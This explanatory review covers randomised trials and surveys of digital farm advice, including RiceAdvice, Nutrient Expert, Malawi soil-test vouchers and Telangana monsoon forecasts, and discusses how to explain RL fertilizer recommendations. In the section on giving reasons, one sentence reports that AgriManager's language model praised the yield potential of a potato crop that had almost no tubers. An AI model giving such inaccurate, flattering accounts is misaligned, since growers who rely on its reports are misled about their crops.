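RiceAdvice is a phone app from the Africa Rice Center (AfricaRice), a research organization. An extension agent enters a farmer's answers to about 20 questions on the field, the usual harvest, prices and the fertilizers available. The agent and the farmer then consider what the farmer can afford and agree on a target yield, typically about 1 tonne per hectare above the farmer's usual yield. The app calculates which fertilizers to apply, how much and when.

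Arouna, Michler and colleagues tested the app with rice growers in Kano state (*One size fits all?*, 2020). AfricaRice's policy brief, *RiceAdvice*, describes the trial's design and reports the gains over the group that received standard advice.

| Group | Villages | Households | Yield gain | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice | 17 | 340 | – | – |
| RiceAdvice | 13 | 260 | 250 kg/ha (7%) | $120/ha (10%) |
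| RiceAdvice and free fertilizer | 5 | 100 | 730 kg/ha (20%) | $275/ha (23%) |

Extension agents visited every farm two to four times a season, including those with standard advice, so the visits do not explain the gains. The amount of fertilizer does not explain them either, since it was about the same on average in all three groups. With RiceAdvice, some farmers used more fertilizer and others less. They also changed the balance between urea and compound fertilizer, and applied the compound fertilizer earlier. Earlier application may have helped most farmers regardless of their field, so personalization may not explain all of the gains.

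In *Uptake of Best Management Practices by Rice Farmers in Nigeria*, Arouna, Dillon and colleagues report non-compliance of about 3 percent in this trial. That probably refers to households that did not receive their assigned treatment, rather than to farmers who departed from the recommended doses.

The profit figures subtract the cost of the free fertilizer, so the larger gain is not simply the value of the gift. The gain is still hard to explain, because yields rose by another 480 kg per hectare without any extra fertilizer. Farmers may have had the right products at the right time, or spent the money they saved on labor. The difference could also be due to chance, since the group had only five villages and one or two with unusually good land or water could have shifted the average.

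Some of AfricaRice's wider claims go well beyond the trial's results. In its brief, AfricaRice says that 8,115 advised farmers produced 7,625 extra tonnes of rice in 2016. At the average farm size of 0.87 hectares, that is about 1.1 tonnes per hectare, more than four times the measured gain from advice alone. This increase is close to the app's usual target, so the estimate may assume that farmers reached the target. AfricaRice also says that universal adoption in Kano would be worth 59 million dollars. At a gain of 120 dollars per hectare, 124,000 farmers growing one crop a year would gain about 13 million dollars. The 59 million figure is consistent with two crops a year and the profit gain of the group given free fertilizer.

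Arouna, Dillon and colleagues planned a trial of RiceAdvice Lite, a simpler version of RiceAdvice, with 440 households in 2024. The trial combines the app with extension visits and training for women, while the comparison group gets none of these, so its main comparison cannot isolate the effect of the app.

### Nutrient Expert and the price of maize

Nutrient Expert makes similar recommendations for maize. It uses a soil fertility model that researchers calibrated with trials in northern Nigeria that left out one nutrient at a time to measure the drop in yield. In *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues tested the tool with 792 households in 99 villages, divided equally among three groups. The first group received the standard regional recommendation. For the second, extension agents used the tool before planting in 2017 and 2018, explained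 the recommendation, estimated the return at the current maize price and left a summary in the local language.

The third group received the same advice plus a range of prices from past selling seasons. In 2017 the low, middle and high prices were 6,625, 8,086 and 10,569 naira per 100 kg bag. If fertilizer added three bags to the harvest, they would sell for 19,875 naira at the low price and 24,258 at the middle one. A farmer who pays 18,000 naira for the fertilizer can see that it is profitable even at the low price. At a cost of 22,000 naira, it is profitable at the middle price but not at the low one.

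*Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023) reports the effects after two years, compared with the standard recommendation.

| Outcome | Advice | Advice and price range |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers using at least three of four recommended practices | +22 points | +34 points |
| Nutrients applied | no clear change | +16 kg/ha (15%) |
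| Yield | +173 kg/ha (8%) | +380 kg/ha (18%) |
| Net revenue | no clear change | +20,515 naira/ha (14%) |

The four practices were combining manure with mineral fertilizer, splitting the nitrogen into several doses, applying some fertilizer at sowing, and placing it beside each plant. Farmers changed these much more readily than the amount of fertilizer they used. In the group with the price range, the tool recommended an average of 247 kg of nutrients per hectare in 2018, compared with the 99 kg farmers had used before the trial. The extra 16 kg closed about a tenth of that gap. The group with standard advice also raised its use by 14 kg, so fertilizer use was increasing anyway.

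Better practices probably explain much of the yield gain, since yields rose in the advice-only group without a clear increase in fertilizer. But they may not explain all of it. If the whole 173 kg came from the 22 percent of farmers who newly reached three practices, each of them would have gained almost 800 kg per hectare, more than a third of a normal harvest. Smaller improvements by other farmers, or a better balance of nutrients, therefore probably contributed.

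Only the recommended amounts and products differed from field to field. The advice on timing and placement was the same for everyone, so Maertens and colleagues suggest that extension services might achieve much of the benefit without a site-specific tool. They estimate that developing such a tool for a new region costs at least 1 million dollars. With price information, the revenue gain was about 67 dollars per hectare, so the tool would have to reach about 15,000 hectares for one season to match that cost, excluding the extension agents' pay. General advice could produce part of the same gain for less money, which makes the tool harder to justify.

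The price range may have worked by making the advice more believable. A farmer who hears only one price may be disappointed after harvest and abandon the new practice. But the extra fertilizer was concentrated among wealthier households, and Oyinbo and colleagues found no significant increase in the poorer half. This could reflect a shortage of cash, fear of losing it, or both.

The same kind of tool can raise or lower fertilizer use. Maertens and colleagues cite a review of 61 studies, nearly all from Asia, in which tailored advice cut fertilizer use by 10 percent and raised yields by 12 percent. Many Asian farmers had been applying too much. In Nigeria, the advice with price information raised greenhouse gas emissions by about 18 percent per hectare, with no clear change per tonne of maize. A reward function that simply penalized fertilizer would suit the Asian farms much better than the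 Nigerian ones.

In these trials, tailored advice raised maize yields in Ethiopia by up to 37 percent when researchers managed the fields, but by an average of 15 percent when farmers received the advice and did the work themselves. Simulators leave out this gap, so a policy that transfers perfectly from a simulator to a research plot could still lose much of its benefit on ordinary farms.

### Soil tests and vouchers in Malawi

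A more recent trial had much less success with tailored advice. Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations*, worked with 2,034 households in 113 villages in central Malawi, where the government subsidizes a standard package of one bag of urea and one bag of compound fertilizer. One group of farmers received a recommendation based on a soil test of their own plot. Another received the recommendation and a voucher worth about 100 dollars for any fertilizer at a nearby shop. The third received neither.

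The recommendation alone had no detectable effect, including on fertilizer use and yield. With the voucher, farmers used about 30 kg more fertilizer on the tested plot. Assefa and colleagues report that yield rose by roughly a third and total production by about 19 percent. Farmers spent the voucher on urea and compound fertilizer in the same proportions as in the government package. Almost nobody bought potassium or lime, even when the soil test showed a need for them.

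The trial had no group that received a voucher without a soil test, so it does not directly measure what the recommendation added. The purchases suggest that the recommendation added very little. The extra maize was worth less than the voucher at local farm prices. Farmers still gained financially, mainly because the voucher replaced fertilizer they would have paid for themselves.

Assefa and colleagues contrast this with a Tanzanian trial in which combining a voucher with a recommendation did change what farmers bought. Of the farmers who received only a voucher, 4 percent used ammonium sulfate, compared with 50 percent of those who also received a recommendation. About 92 percent of the Tanzanian plots lacked sulfur, so most farmers could have received the same simple message. In Malawi, the advice may have failed because shops did not stock the products, because farmers distrusted unfamiliar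 ones, or because the recommendation was hard to follow. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to choose their crops and prepare land before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early start gives a longer growing season, while a three-week delay reduces rice yields by about 2 to 3 percent and cotton yields by 5 to 9 percent. Some farmers expect the rain up to four weeks earlier than others.

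Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, tested whether forecasting the monsoon's onset would help farmers in India. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the expected onset. In 2022, 100 villages received the forecast, 50 received insurance that paid out according to the weather, and 100 received neither, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

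The researchers measured beliefs in steps:

1. In early May, before giving anyone the forecast, they asked each farmer when the monsoon would arrive. They also measured how certain the farmer was.
2. They told the forecast group that the rain would probably start between June 11 and 19, pause from June 20 to 29, and then continue.
3. A few weeks later, they asked all the farmers about the onset again.
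4. After the harvest, they recorded what farmers had planted, spent and earned.

Because the researchers asked farmers before the forecast when they expected rain, they could compare farmers who had the same expectations. The forecast was bad news for a farmer who had expected early rain, and the right comparison is a farmer in another village who had also expected early rain but heard no forecast.

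In the forecast villages, beliefs ended up 27 percent closer to the predicted date than in the comparison villages. On average, farmers behaved as if they had used this formula:

new belief = old belief + 0.27 × (forecast − old belief)

A farmer whose guess was 20 days from the forecast would move a little over 5 days towards it. Farmers trusted the forecast only partly, even though the researchers had worked with ICRISAT, a respected crop research institute in Hyderabad, to make it credible. This partial trust was still enough to change what farmers did.

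| Forecast compared with the farmer's expectation | Land planted | Crops | Non-farm business activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later (bad news) | −22% | 31% less likely to add a crop | +42% |
| About the same | no change | no change | – |
| Earlier (good news) | +21% | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop | −35% |

The evidence is weaker for the business changes than for land and crops. In the 2024 version of the study, farmers who received good news also spent 34 percent more on inputs such as seed and fertilizer.

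If the good-news and bad-news groups were equally large, the changes in land would almost cancel out. Anyone who looked only at the average would then have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast. The same problem could arise with an adviser that correctly tells some farmers to use more water or nitrogen and others to use less.

Farmers who received insurance, by contrast, invested more on average but did not change their crops, because insurance reduces the losses from a bad season but does not help farmers predict one. The increase in investment came mainly from farmers who expected early rain, the same group that cut back after hearing the forecast. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that beliefs drive what farmers do.

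### Did the forecast make farmers better off?

Severe floods make the harvest results hard to interpret. When the researchers left out flooded farms, profits matched the changes in planting more closely. J-PAL reports that profits fell by 341 dollars for farmers who received bad news and rose by 493 dollars for those who received good news, but both estimates are imprecise. Earlier, with all farms included, Burlig and colleagues found no clear change in profit after good news.

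The forecast was accurate, but the farmers who cut back because of it seem to have earned less from their crops than similar farmers who never heard it. They may have made up some of the difference elsewhere. In the 2024 version, they had about half as much debt and did more non-farm business, but their mental health was worse. J-PAL reports that food consumption per person rose by 7 percent across everyone who received the forecast. Accurate advice can therefore help farmers on average even if some who follow it earn less from their crops.

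A single season also cannot show how trust changes after a wrong forecast. Tests on past weather suggest that this forecast is right in about 73 percent of years, so farmers can expect it to be wrong roughly one year in four. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) ran an experiment on how farmers form beliefs about a forecast's accuracy, but it covered only forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

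### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025). Precision Development, a nonprofit, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. To make the forecasts, the University of Chicago team that evaluated the models combined historical data, a European AI weather model and NeuralGCM, which mixes physics with machine learning.

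There is good evidence that the forecasts were accurate. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that AI models predicted the onset of the rains weeks ahead in years outside their training data. The 2025 forecasts also captured an unusual several-week pause in the monsoon's advance. The researchers chose models by how well they predicted when farmers could safely plant, rather than by general measures of weather accuracy.

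The evidence that farmers benefited is much weaker. In the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, a ministry official describes the program as "empowering farmers to plan agricultural activities with greater confidence", which is a claim about its purpose. The program reached 38 million farmers, but that figure does not show how many read the message or changed their plans. As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured the program's effect on planting or income.

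The Telangana trial makes it plausible that the government's forecasts benefit farmers, and J-PAL says the trial's findings helped inform the government's decision to expand them. But the researchers in Telangana delivered a different forecast, worked with a trusted institute and visited farmers more than once. A text message costs far less than these visits but might persuade fewer farmers.

Sending forecasts to so many farmers also creates risks that a trial in 100 villages cannot measure. One wrong forecast could mislead farmers in many states in the same season, whereas errors in a fertilizer app are more likely to vary from field to field. Even an accurate forecast could lower the price of a cash crop if enough farmers planted it in response.

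### Chat services for smallholders

No randomised trial of an AI chat service for smallholders appears to have reported effects on harvests or income by early December 2026. Counts of users or questions answered do not measure these effects, because a farmer may ask for advice and then ignore it.

Trials of simpler digital messages offer some guidance. *Impact of training and digital extension services on agricultural technology adoption* reports a trial in which trainers encouraged rice growers in Nepal to split their urea into three doses instead of applying it all at planting. Training alone raised the share who did so by 6.2 percentage points, and training with digital reminders raised it by 11.4. The reminders may have helped because the second and third doses came 21 and 50 days after planting, when farmers could easily have forgotten the training.

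A chat service could send such reminders and also answer questions about them. A useful trial would compare it with ordinary text messages containing the same recommendations. If the comparison group received no advice, a benefit of the reminders could be mistaken for a benefit of the conversation. The trial should also record whether farmers could buy what the service recommended. In Malawi, even money and a soil test did not lead farmers to buy unfamiliar products.

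### What made the advice usable

Farmers could act on the Telangana forecast because it arrived before they had committed their land and money. A forecast of tomorrow's rain might help them time a fertilizer dose, but it comes too late for them to change crops. The Nigerian maize advice also came before planting, when farmers could still buy different fertilizer and plan to apply some at sowing.

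Local calibration was not enough by itself. Plot-specific soil tests in Malawi had no effect without a voucher, and critics argue that soil varies too much within a field for such tests to be reliable. Simple tools sometimes did better. Assefa and colleagues cite a trial in Bangladesh in which farmers who compared their rice leaves with a color chart and followed a basic rule used 8 percent less urea without losing yield.

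Cash mattered most when following the advice required much more spending. RiceAdvice adjusted its target to the farmer's budget, and rice growers could follow it with about the same amount of fertilizer as before. Nutrient Expert recommended about two and a half times what maize growers had been using, and the growers adopted the cheap practices but mostly didn't change the amount of fertilizer. An RL policy that maximizes profit without a spending limit could make the same kind of recommendation. The policy's designers could include the farmer's budget among the observations and rule out doses that exceed it.

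People delivered the advice in both Nigerian trials and in Malawi, so these results do not show how much farmers trust software. Researchers could measure that by having agents give two groups identical recommendations, presented to one group as the agent's own judgment and to the other as the app's output. Advice from an RL policy that revises the dose every week would be harder to deliver, because extension agents in Kano visited each farm only two to four times a season. None of these trials tested whether farmers would follow advice that kept changing between visits.

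## What farmers and crop advisers want from AI advice

Randomised trials record what farmers do with advice, but they take years and seldom show which feature of the advice mattered. Surveys and choice experiments are faster, and several have recently asked farmers and crop advisers about AI. North American advisers preferred simple tools they could overrule, rather than the most accurate tools. Most German farmers in another study would pay less for an AI tool's advice than for equally good advice from a person. But these are stated preferences, which do not always match what people choose or do.

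### A choice experiment with crop advisers

Certified Crop Advisers help North American farmers with fertilizer, pests and irrigation. Researchers from Virginia Tech and the University of Vermont, led by the sociologist Maaz Gardezi, ran a choice experiment with more than 2,000 of them. The American Society of Agronomy (2020) reported about 11,100 certified advisers in 2020, so the sample may be nearly a fifth of the profession.

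In a choice experiment, people choose between imaginary products whose features vary. Nobody has to say how important each feature is, because researchers infer it from many choices. A common model gives each product a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

score = a × accuracy + b × control of data − c × price

chance of choosing A over B = e^(score A) ÷ (e^(score A) + e^(score B))

Suppose a is 0.05 per percentage point of accuracy, b is 1 if users control their data and 0 if not, and c is 0.002 per dollar a year. Two tools cost the same. One is 95 percent accurate but its maker owns the data, and the other is 85 percent accurate but lets users control their data. The second scores 0.5 higher, so about 62 percent of people would choose it. Dividing b by c gives what data control is worth to users, which is 500 dollars a year in this example.

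In the real experiment, the tools differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, the data they required and who owned those data. The University of Vermont reports which features advisers preferred but not the estimated weights. Cost and control of data were among the strongest predictors of which tool advisers chose. They ranked tools that gave users full or shared control of the data far above those that gave a company exclusive ownership. They also preferred tools that relied on satellite data and needed little typing to "ultra-accurate" ones that needed a lot of farm data. They liked being able to calibrate a tool to local conditions, edit its recommendations and check them in the field.

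In a choice experiment by Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens (2019), Nigerian extension agents also generally preferred fertilizer tools that were easy and fast, although some put accuracy first.

An RL tool that needs fewer inputs may be easier to sell but give worse advice. AgriManager's maize policy lost most of its advantage without data on soil moisture and nutrients, and Yield Prophet was more accurate in paddocks with good soil measurements. Without the weights, it is hard to know how much accuracy the advisers would give up for fewer inputs.

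According to the University of Vermont, crop advisers do not want AI to replace them, and a tool that needs an expert to edit its output protects their jobs. Their preferences are therefore better evidence of which tools they would adopt than of which tools would serve farmers best.

### How averse are farmers to algorithms?

Algorithm aversion means preferring human advice to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm's is at least as good. *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) measured it in an online survey of 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024. The farmers imagined buying advice on spraying wheat against fungal disease from either a human adviser or an AI tool. The researchers told them that both options needed the same data and took the same time.

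Each farmer chose between the adviser and the tool three times. Each time, the survey showed a past success rate of 85, 90 or 95 percent for each option. A 90 percent rate meant the advice had improved the farm's economic result nine times in ten. Farmers then moved a slider to show how much more they would pay for one than the other. A farmer with no aversion would pay the same for both when the success rates were equal.

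Most farmers would pay more for a human adviser than for an AI tool that performs equally well. In a later version of the study, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), the AI tool had to outperform the adviser by 11 to 30 percent before most farmers valued the two equally. If both performed equally well, the tool had to cost 21 to 56 percent less.

The performance figure is partly an extrapolation, because the success rates in the survey never differed by more than 10 percentage points. If the adviser succeeds 85 percent of the time, a tool would have to succeed 110 percent of the time to do 30 percent better, so no improvement in accuracy alone could win over those farmers. The price discount is much easier to achieve, because one program can serve thousands of farms. If an adviser charges 100 euros, the tool would have to cost between 44 and 79 euros.

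The survey also measured farmers' anxiety about AI with 16 statements. More anxious farmers were less willing to use or pay for the tool at any given level of performance. However, the statistical model estimated each farmer's anxiety partly from the payment choices, so it is less surprising that anxiety predicted those choices.

It is also unclear how much of this preference is bias. Most of the farmers had had good or excellent experiences with their human adviser over the previous five years and rather bad ones with older software. They may have doubted that the AI tool's success rate would hold on their own farms. A success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are, and farmers might expect a program's rare mistakes to be worse than a person's. Massfeller and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including fear of harming a long relationship with an adviser and the belief that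 other farmers would disapprove. Their data do not separate these explanations, and the purchases were hypothetical, so the farmers did not have to pay for the option they chose.

### What farmers report about AI

Many farmers already use general chatbots. MorganMyers, a US agricultural marketing firm, surveyed farmers, ranchers and retailers for a report released around June 2026. The firm concluded that AI use on farms was still experimental (Zimmerman, 2026, *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm*). Greenhouse Grower's *AI's Reach in Agriculture Is Expanding, but So Are Concerns* reports that 75 percent of farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their operations, and nearly half of those users did so at least weekly. That is a little over a third of all respondents. Valley News Today's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* instead reports that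 48 percent of all respondents were weekly users, probably because it applied the figure for chatbot users to everyone.

The sample included only 166 producers, so even with random sampling the percentages could be off by 7 or 8 points. Only 24 percent fully or somewhat trusted AI recommendations for their business, and 45 percent were uncomfortable letting AI influence real decisions. Yet 40 percent used AI for crop planning or planting decisions. If the trust and use figures cover the same group, at least 16 percent of the farmers use AI for these decisions without trusting it. They may ask a chatbot for ideas but still decide by other means.

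In the survey, 62 percent of respondents said results from real farms would increase their trust, 30 percent chose the ability to override the AI, and 27 percent chose transparent data sources. Row crop farmers, the most likely customers for the policies trained on maize and wheat, were less enthusiastic than dairy producers. About 55 percent of row crop farmers reported low or no use of AI.

Farmers see less value in AI than these usage figures might suggest. Purdue University's *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026) reports a June survey of 400 US farmers, in which 52 percent saw no meaningful benefit from AI or data-driven tools. Another 23 percent thought the main benefit would be higher production. About 63 percent expected the tools' recommendations to be difficult to follow sometimes, and 22 percent expected them to be difficult to follow often. The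 question did not distinguish advice that is hard to understand from advice that is hard to carry out. A better explanation would help a farmer who doesn't understand the advice, but a farmer whose sprayer is in use elsewhere needs a different recommendation.

In *Drivers and Barriers to Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Agriculture*, Alkhwaldi, Noteboom and Abdulmuhsin (2026) examined which beliefs go with an intention to adopt AI, using an online survey of 489 farmers in the US Midwest between January and March 2026. The table shows how strongly each belief predicted the intention, with the other beliefs held constant. The value of 0.337 for trust means that the intention is about a third of a standard deviation higher when trust is one standard deviation higher.

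| Belief | Link with intention to adopt |
|---|---|
| AI would improve results | +0.377 |
| AI would be easy to use | +0.345 |
| The technology is trustworthy | +0.337 |
| Farm data would be insecure | −0.251 |
| People who matter to the farmer favor AI | +0.177 |
| Help and resources are available | +0.164 |

Together these beliefs account for 55 percent of the variation in intention. But all the answers came from the same questionnaire, so they cannot show that raising trust would cause anyone to adopt AI. A farmer who already wants the technology may also be inclined to call it useful, easy and trustworthy. The researchers recruited partly through social media and required some experience with digital farming, so the least interested farmers are missing. The study also measured only intention, and it is easier to say you intend to use AI than to pay for a subscription.

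Farmers who share a concern may still need different things. Researchers grouped 312 South Dakota farmers by their worries about machine-learning advice. Science Societies reports that 70 percent were "apprehensive adopters", most of them concerned about security, cost and their own knowledge, and somewhat concerned about whether the recommendations were reliable. Another 22 percent were the most risk averse. In Science Societies' *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools*, Gardezi says that many farmers discuss decisions about such advice with an adviser, so both may need to be convinced.

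### Stated wishes and actual choices

A master's thesis from Missouri, *Factors influencing the adoption of AI-based technology in agriculture*, studied an app that detects pests. In focus groups, participants named ease of use, data ownership and higher net returns as the most important features. A choice experiment with 104 Midwestern farmers then varied the app's price, data rules, autonomy and technical support. Only price had a clear effect on whether farmers chose the app.

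Farmers may still care who controls their data. A sample of 104 can easily miss a moderate effect, and the thesis found that farmers differed widely in what they valued. If half of them would pay extra for an app that acts by itself and the other half would pay just as much to avoid one, the average effect is zero. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the top answer in a discussion is the feature that will sell a product.

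Interviews in Alberta, Canada, suggest that farmers may use a tool without acting on its advice. For *Beyond cost-benefit*, Ishaque, Huda and Lhermie interviewed five producers, four technology providers, three people from industry and two government officials. One agronomist said many farmers adopt a new app, but adoption "drops significantly" when the decision is to apply different fertilizer rates in different fields. Counts of downloads or active users would not show this drop.

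Technology providers were also more positive than producers. One provider cited an internal survey in which most clients reported a three-to-one return. Most of the producers had been disappointed with variable-rate technology, which changes the dose of fertilizer or seed within a field. A farmer with 17,500 acres (about 7,100 hectares) said that "it hasn't really worked that well for us". Five producers are too few to establish a typical return. However, the researchers found participants through technology providers they already knew, which should have favored satisfied customers and makes the disappointment more significant.

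### Giving a reason for the recommendation

Farmers and advisers often ask for transparency, which can mean several things, most directly a reason for today's recommendation. An RL policy's network only turns numbers into an action and does not store a reason, but designers can build one from the parts of the reward.

Suppose a policy can apply 0, 40 or 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare today. The designers train one network to predict the value of the grain and another to predict the cost of fertilizer from today until harvest, instead of training a single network to predict total profit. Subtracting the predicted cost from the predicted grain value gives the Q-value of each action. All the numbers below are invented.

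| Dose today (kg/ha) | Grain (€/ha) | Fertilizer from today on (€/ha) | Q-value (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,470 | 50 | 1,420 |
| 40 | 1,530 | 50 | 1,480 |
| 80 | 1,555 | 80 | 1,475 |

The table shows why the policy recommends 40 kg. Waiting would save no fertilizer, because the crop would still need it later, and the delay would cost 60 euros of grain. Applying 80 kg would add 25 euros of grain for 30 euros of fertilizer. The grower can see that this is only 5 euros worse than applying 40 kg, so there is little reason to dispute the recommendation.

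Another method is to change one input until the recommendation changes. The result might be, "With 30 kg more nitrate in the soil, the advice would be to apply nothing." From this, the grower can see which measurement is worth checking. The result can mislead if the changed input creates a situation that never occurs, such as dry soil the day after heavy rain.

A language model can write a fluent explanation for an action without either method, but the explanation may not describe what produced the action. AgriManager's model wrote favorably about the yield potential of a potato crop that had almost no tubers.

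There is little evidence that explaining a recommendation changes what farmers do. Massfeller and colleagues cite research from other fields in which people trusted a recommendation less when they could not see the reasoning behind it, especially if it contradicted their own judgment. In the Nigerian maize trial, extension agents explained the tool's recommendation to everyone who received it, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the explanation.

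### Letting the farmer try another option

A "what if" simulation lets farmers compare their own choice with the policy's. The program copies the current state of the simulated field, applies the farmer's choice, and runs the season to harvest under many years of weather. It repeats this for the policy's choice with the same weather, so any difference in the results comes from the decision.

In the example above, 80 kg might earn 40 euros more than 40 kg in 40 of 100 simulated seasons and 35 euros less in the other 60. The average difference is still −5 euros, but the farmer now learns when the larger dose pays. If the good seasons are mostly those with a wet spring, a farmer with soggy fields has good reason not to follow the advice.

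The designers have to decide how to manage the rest of the simulated season. If the policy takes over after today's dose, it may compensate for a poor choice and make the farmer's option look better than it would on the farm. Continuing the farmer's usual plan makes the comparison more realistic, but the farmer has to describe that plan.

The evidence that farmers act on such simulations comes mainly from FARMSCAPE, which had no comparison group. An RL service could start, as FARMSCAPE did, by simulating last year's crop so that the farmer can check the result against the real harvest.

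### Showing a range of outcomes

The same simulations also give a range of harvests, as in Yield Prophet. Designers can instead train the network to predict several points in the range, such as the profit that the policy would exceed in nine seasons out of ten. This needs no simulation when the farmer asks for advice.

Both methods give too narrow a range if they ignore errors in the simulator. Suppose weather alone makes yields vary with a standard deviation of 800 kg per hectare, and the simulator's own errors have a standard deviation of 600 kg. If the two are independent, the combined figure is:

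√(800² + 600²) = 1,000 kg per hectare

A service can test its yield ranges against past harvests. If ranges meant to contain the real yield 80 percent of the time contain it only 50 percent of the time, growers are taking more risk than the service tells them.

The best evidence that a range affects decisions is the Nigerian maize trial, where farmers who also received a range of maize prices changed their practices more. Farmers know prices from experience, but to use a range of simulated yields they would also have to trust the simulator.

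Giving farmers a range can also lead them to reject good advice. A technology provider in Alberta said that a tool might bring no benefit in three years out of ten, much like fertilizer. Farmers may decline to buy if they hear this in advance, but without the warning they may give up after the first bad year.

### Replacing the policy with a simple rule

Designers can turn a policy into a rule that fits on a card. They run the policy through thousands of simulated seasons, record each situation and action, and fit a small decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the crop has flowered and whether the top 30 cm of soil is dry.

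The designers then have to run the rule in the simulator, because agreement with the policy is a poor measure of the rule's quality. If a policy fertilizes on five days of a 160-day season, the rule "never fertilize" agrees with it on 155 days, or 97 percent of the time, but starves the crop. The designers need to know how much profit or pollution control the grower loses by following the rule instead of the policy. That loss can be small, as in Turchetta and colleagues' five-year maize simulations, where a learned calendar earned nearly as much as the policy with full information.

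Evidence from real farms is stronger for simple rules than for the other explanations. FARMSCAPE farmers kept using their own rules about the depth of moist soil long after they had stopped using the simulator, and rice growers in Bangladesh used less urea when they followed a leaf color chart. None of these rules came from an RL policy, but a grower who uses a rule has no reason to care where it came from. A rule also lets the grower spot a mistake, such as advice to irrigate soil that is visibly wet.

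A rule fits only the conditions in which its designers derived it. If the price of nitrogen doubles, a policy that takes prices as an input can adjust its advice, but the printed card stays the same until someone updates it.

### Results from nearby fields

Most farmers in the MorganMyers survey wanted results from real farms, which no one can compute from the policy. To get them, someone has to follow the advice in one part of a field and the farmer's usual practice in another, then weigh both harvests. The service can then use soil, climate and crop records to find the trials most similar to a new customer's field.

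One neighbor's result means little. Suppose the difference between two strips varies from field to field with a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare, and the policy's true average gain is 0.2 tonnes. With n fields, the standard error of the average is:

1 ÷ √n tonnes per hectare

A trial needs about 100 fields to reduce the random error in the measured gain to 0.1 tonnes, half the gain itself. With four fields the error is 0.5 tonnes, so the policy could easily look useless or brilliant. In the Nebraska contest, two farms with almost identical management differed by 1.6 tonnes. A seller who shows only the best of 100 trials can make worthless advice look excellent, so growers should ask for the results from every field that took part.

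Massfeller and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing other farmers use a technology influenced whether farmers adopted it. But copying a neighbor is not always wise, because the neighbor may have different soil or be copying someone else.

### Testing which explanation works

None of the surveys and trials described above gave farmers the same RL recommendation with different explanations. An experiment that was still being designed at the University of Bonn in mid-2025 would come closer. *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers' risk assessment* (Massfeller, 2025) proposes testing whether farmers become more willing to follow AI advice on plant disease when they are told, for example, how uncertain it is, what errors would cost, or that they can get insurance against losses. As answers arrive, the experiment would assign more farmers to the information that seems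 to work best, as the Mali trial does with fertilizer practices.

Willingness to follow advice is an incomplete measure of success, because some advice is wrong. If an explanation makes farmers 20 percent more likely to accept good and bad recommendations alike, it hasn't helped them distinguish between the two. An experiment could include a few recommendations that agronomists know to be poor and check whether the explanation helps farmers reject them. This test would be safest on paper. A field trial could then compare the best explanations using only sound advice, with machinery records to show what farmers actually applied.

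### Control of farm data

"Data ownership" covers several separate rights. A farmer may want to see the records, stop others from seeing them, move them to another adviser or have them deleted. Owning the records does not guarantee any control over a policy that a company has already trained on them, and deleting a record such as last year's yield map does not change that policy.

Farmers have practical reasons to care who sees their data. A record of yields and fertilizer could let a supplier estimate how much a farmer would pay, a landowner how much rent the land could bear, or a regulator how large the nitrogen surplus is. Some of these uses would benefit others, especially people who drink the local water, but a farmer who expects them may withhold data or enter false figures.

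Withholding data also hurts other growers. Simulators need records from many soils and seasons, and the Dutch wheat policy did badly on sandy land because it had trained on only one soil. Sharing records improves the advice for everyone, but each farm gains little from its own contribution. Shared control, which the crop advisers accepted, could help if a cooperative or university held the records and members decided how companies could use them. Gardezi calls data ownership, "especially shared or open models", pivotal to adoption.

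### Responsibility for bad advice

A farmer who loses money after following a recommendation may struggle to show that the advice was at fault, because the result depends on the weather as well as the quality of the advice. Several parties could also share the blame, including the policy developer, the weather data supplier, the adviser who passed on the recommendation and the farmer who entered the wrong soil type. A service can make such disputes easier to settle by saving the inputs, the policy version, the recommendation and any later changes.

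Many farmers and advisers want to be able to override the advice, but whoever makes the final decision also takes on more of the responsibility. A developer could offer an edit button partly to shift that responsibility, and then blame the adviser for not using it.

With a guarantee, farmers can be compensated without proving that the provider was at fault. Massfeller and colleagues mention a disease-control service from the German chemical company BASF that compensates wheat growers if they follow a recommendation and it fails. This gives the provider a reason to avoid failures and lets a cautious farmer try the advice, but it can also encourage the provider to recommend too much spraying. If an extra spray costs the farmer 40 euros per hectare and reduces the chance of a 200-euro payout from 5 to 2 percent, the provider saves 6 euros on average, plus any profit from selling the fungicide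 itself.

### Advice from businesses that sell inputs

Many US farmers get advice from the retailer that sells and spreads their fertilizer. Retailers know the local fields and need their customers to stay in business, but they also earn more when they sell more. AgFunderNews' *AI could be ‘the next thing’ to move agronomic recommendations forward* describes a survey in which dealers had profited from precision soil sampling and fertilizer application for over a decade, while many lost money on satellite or aerial images and drones. Dealers therefore have more reason to offer advice tied to a sale than standalone advice.

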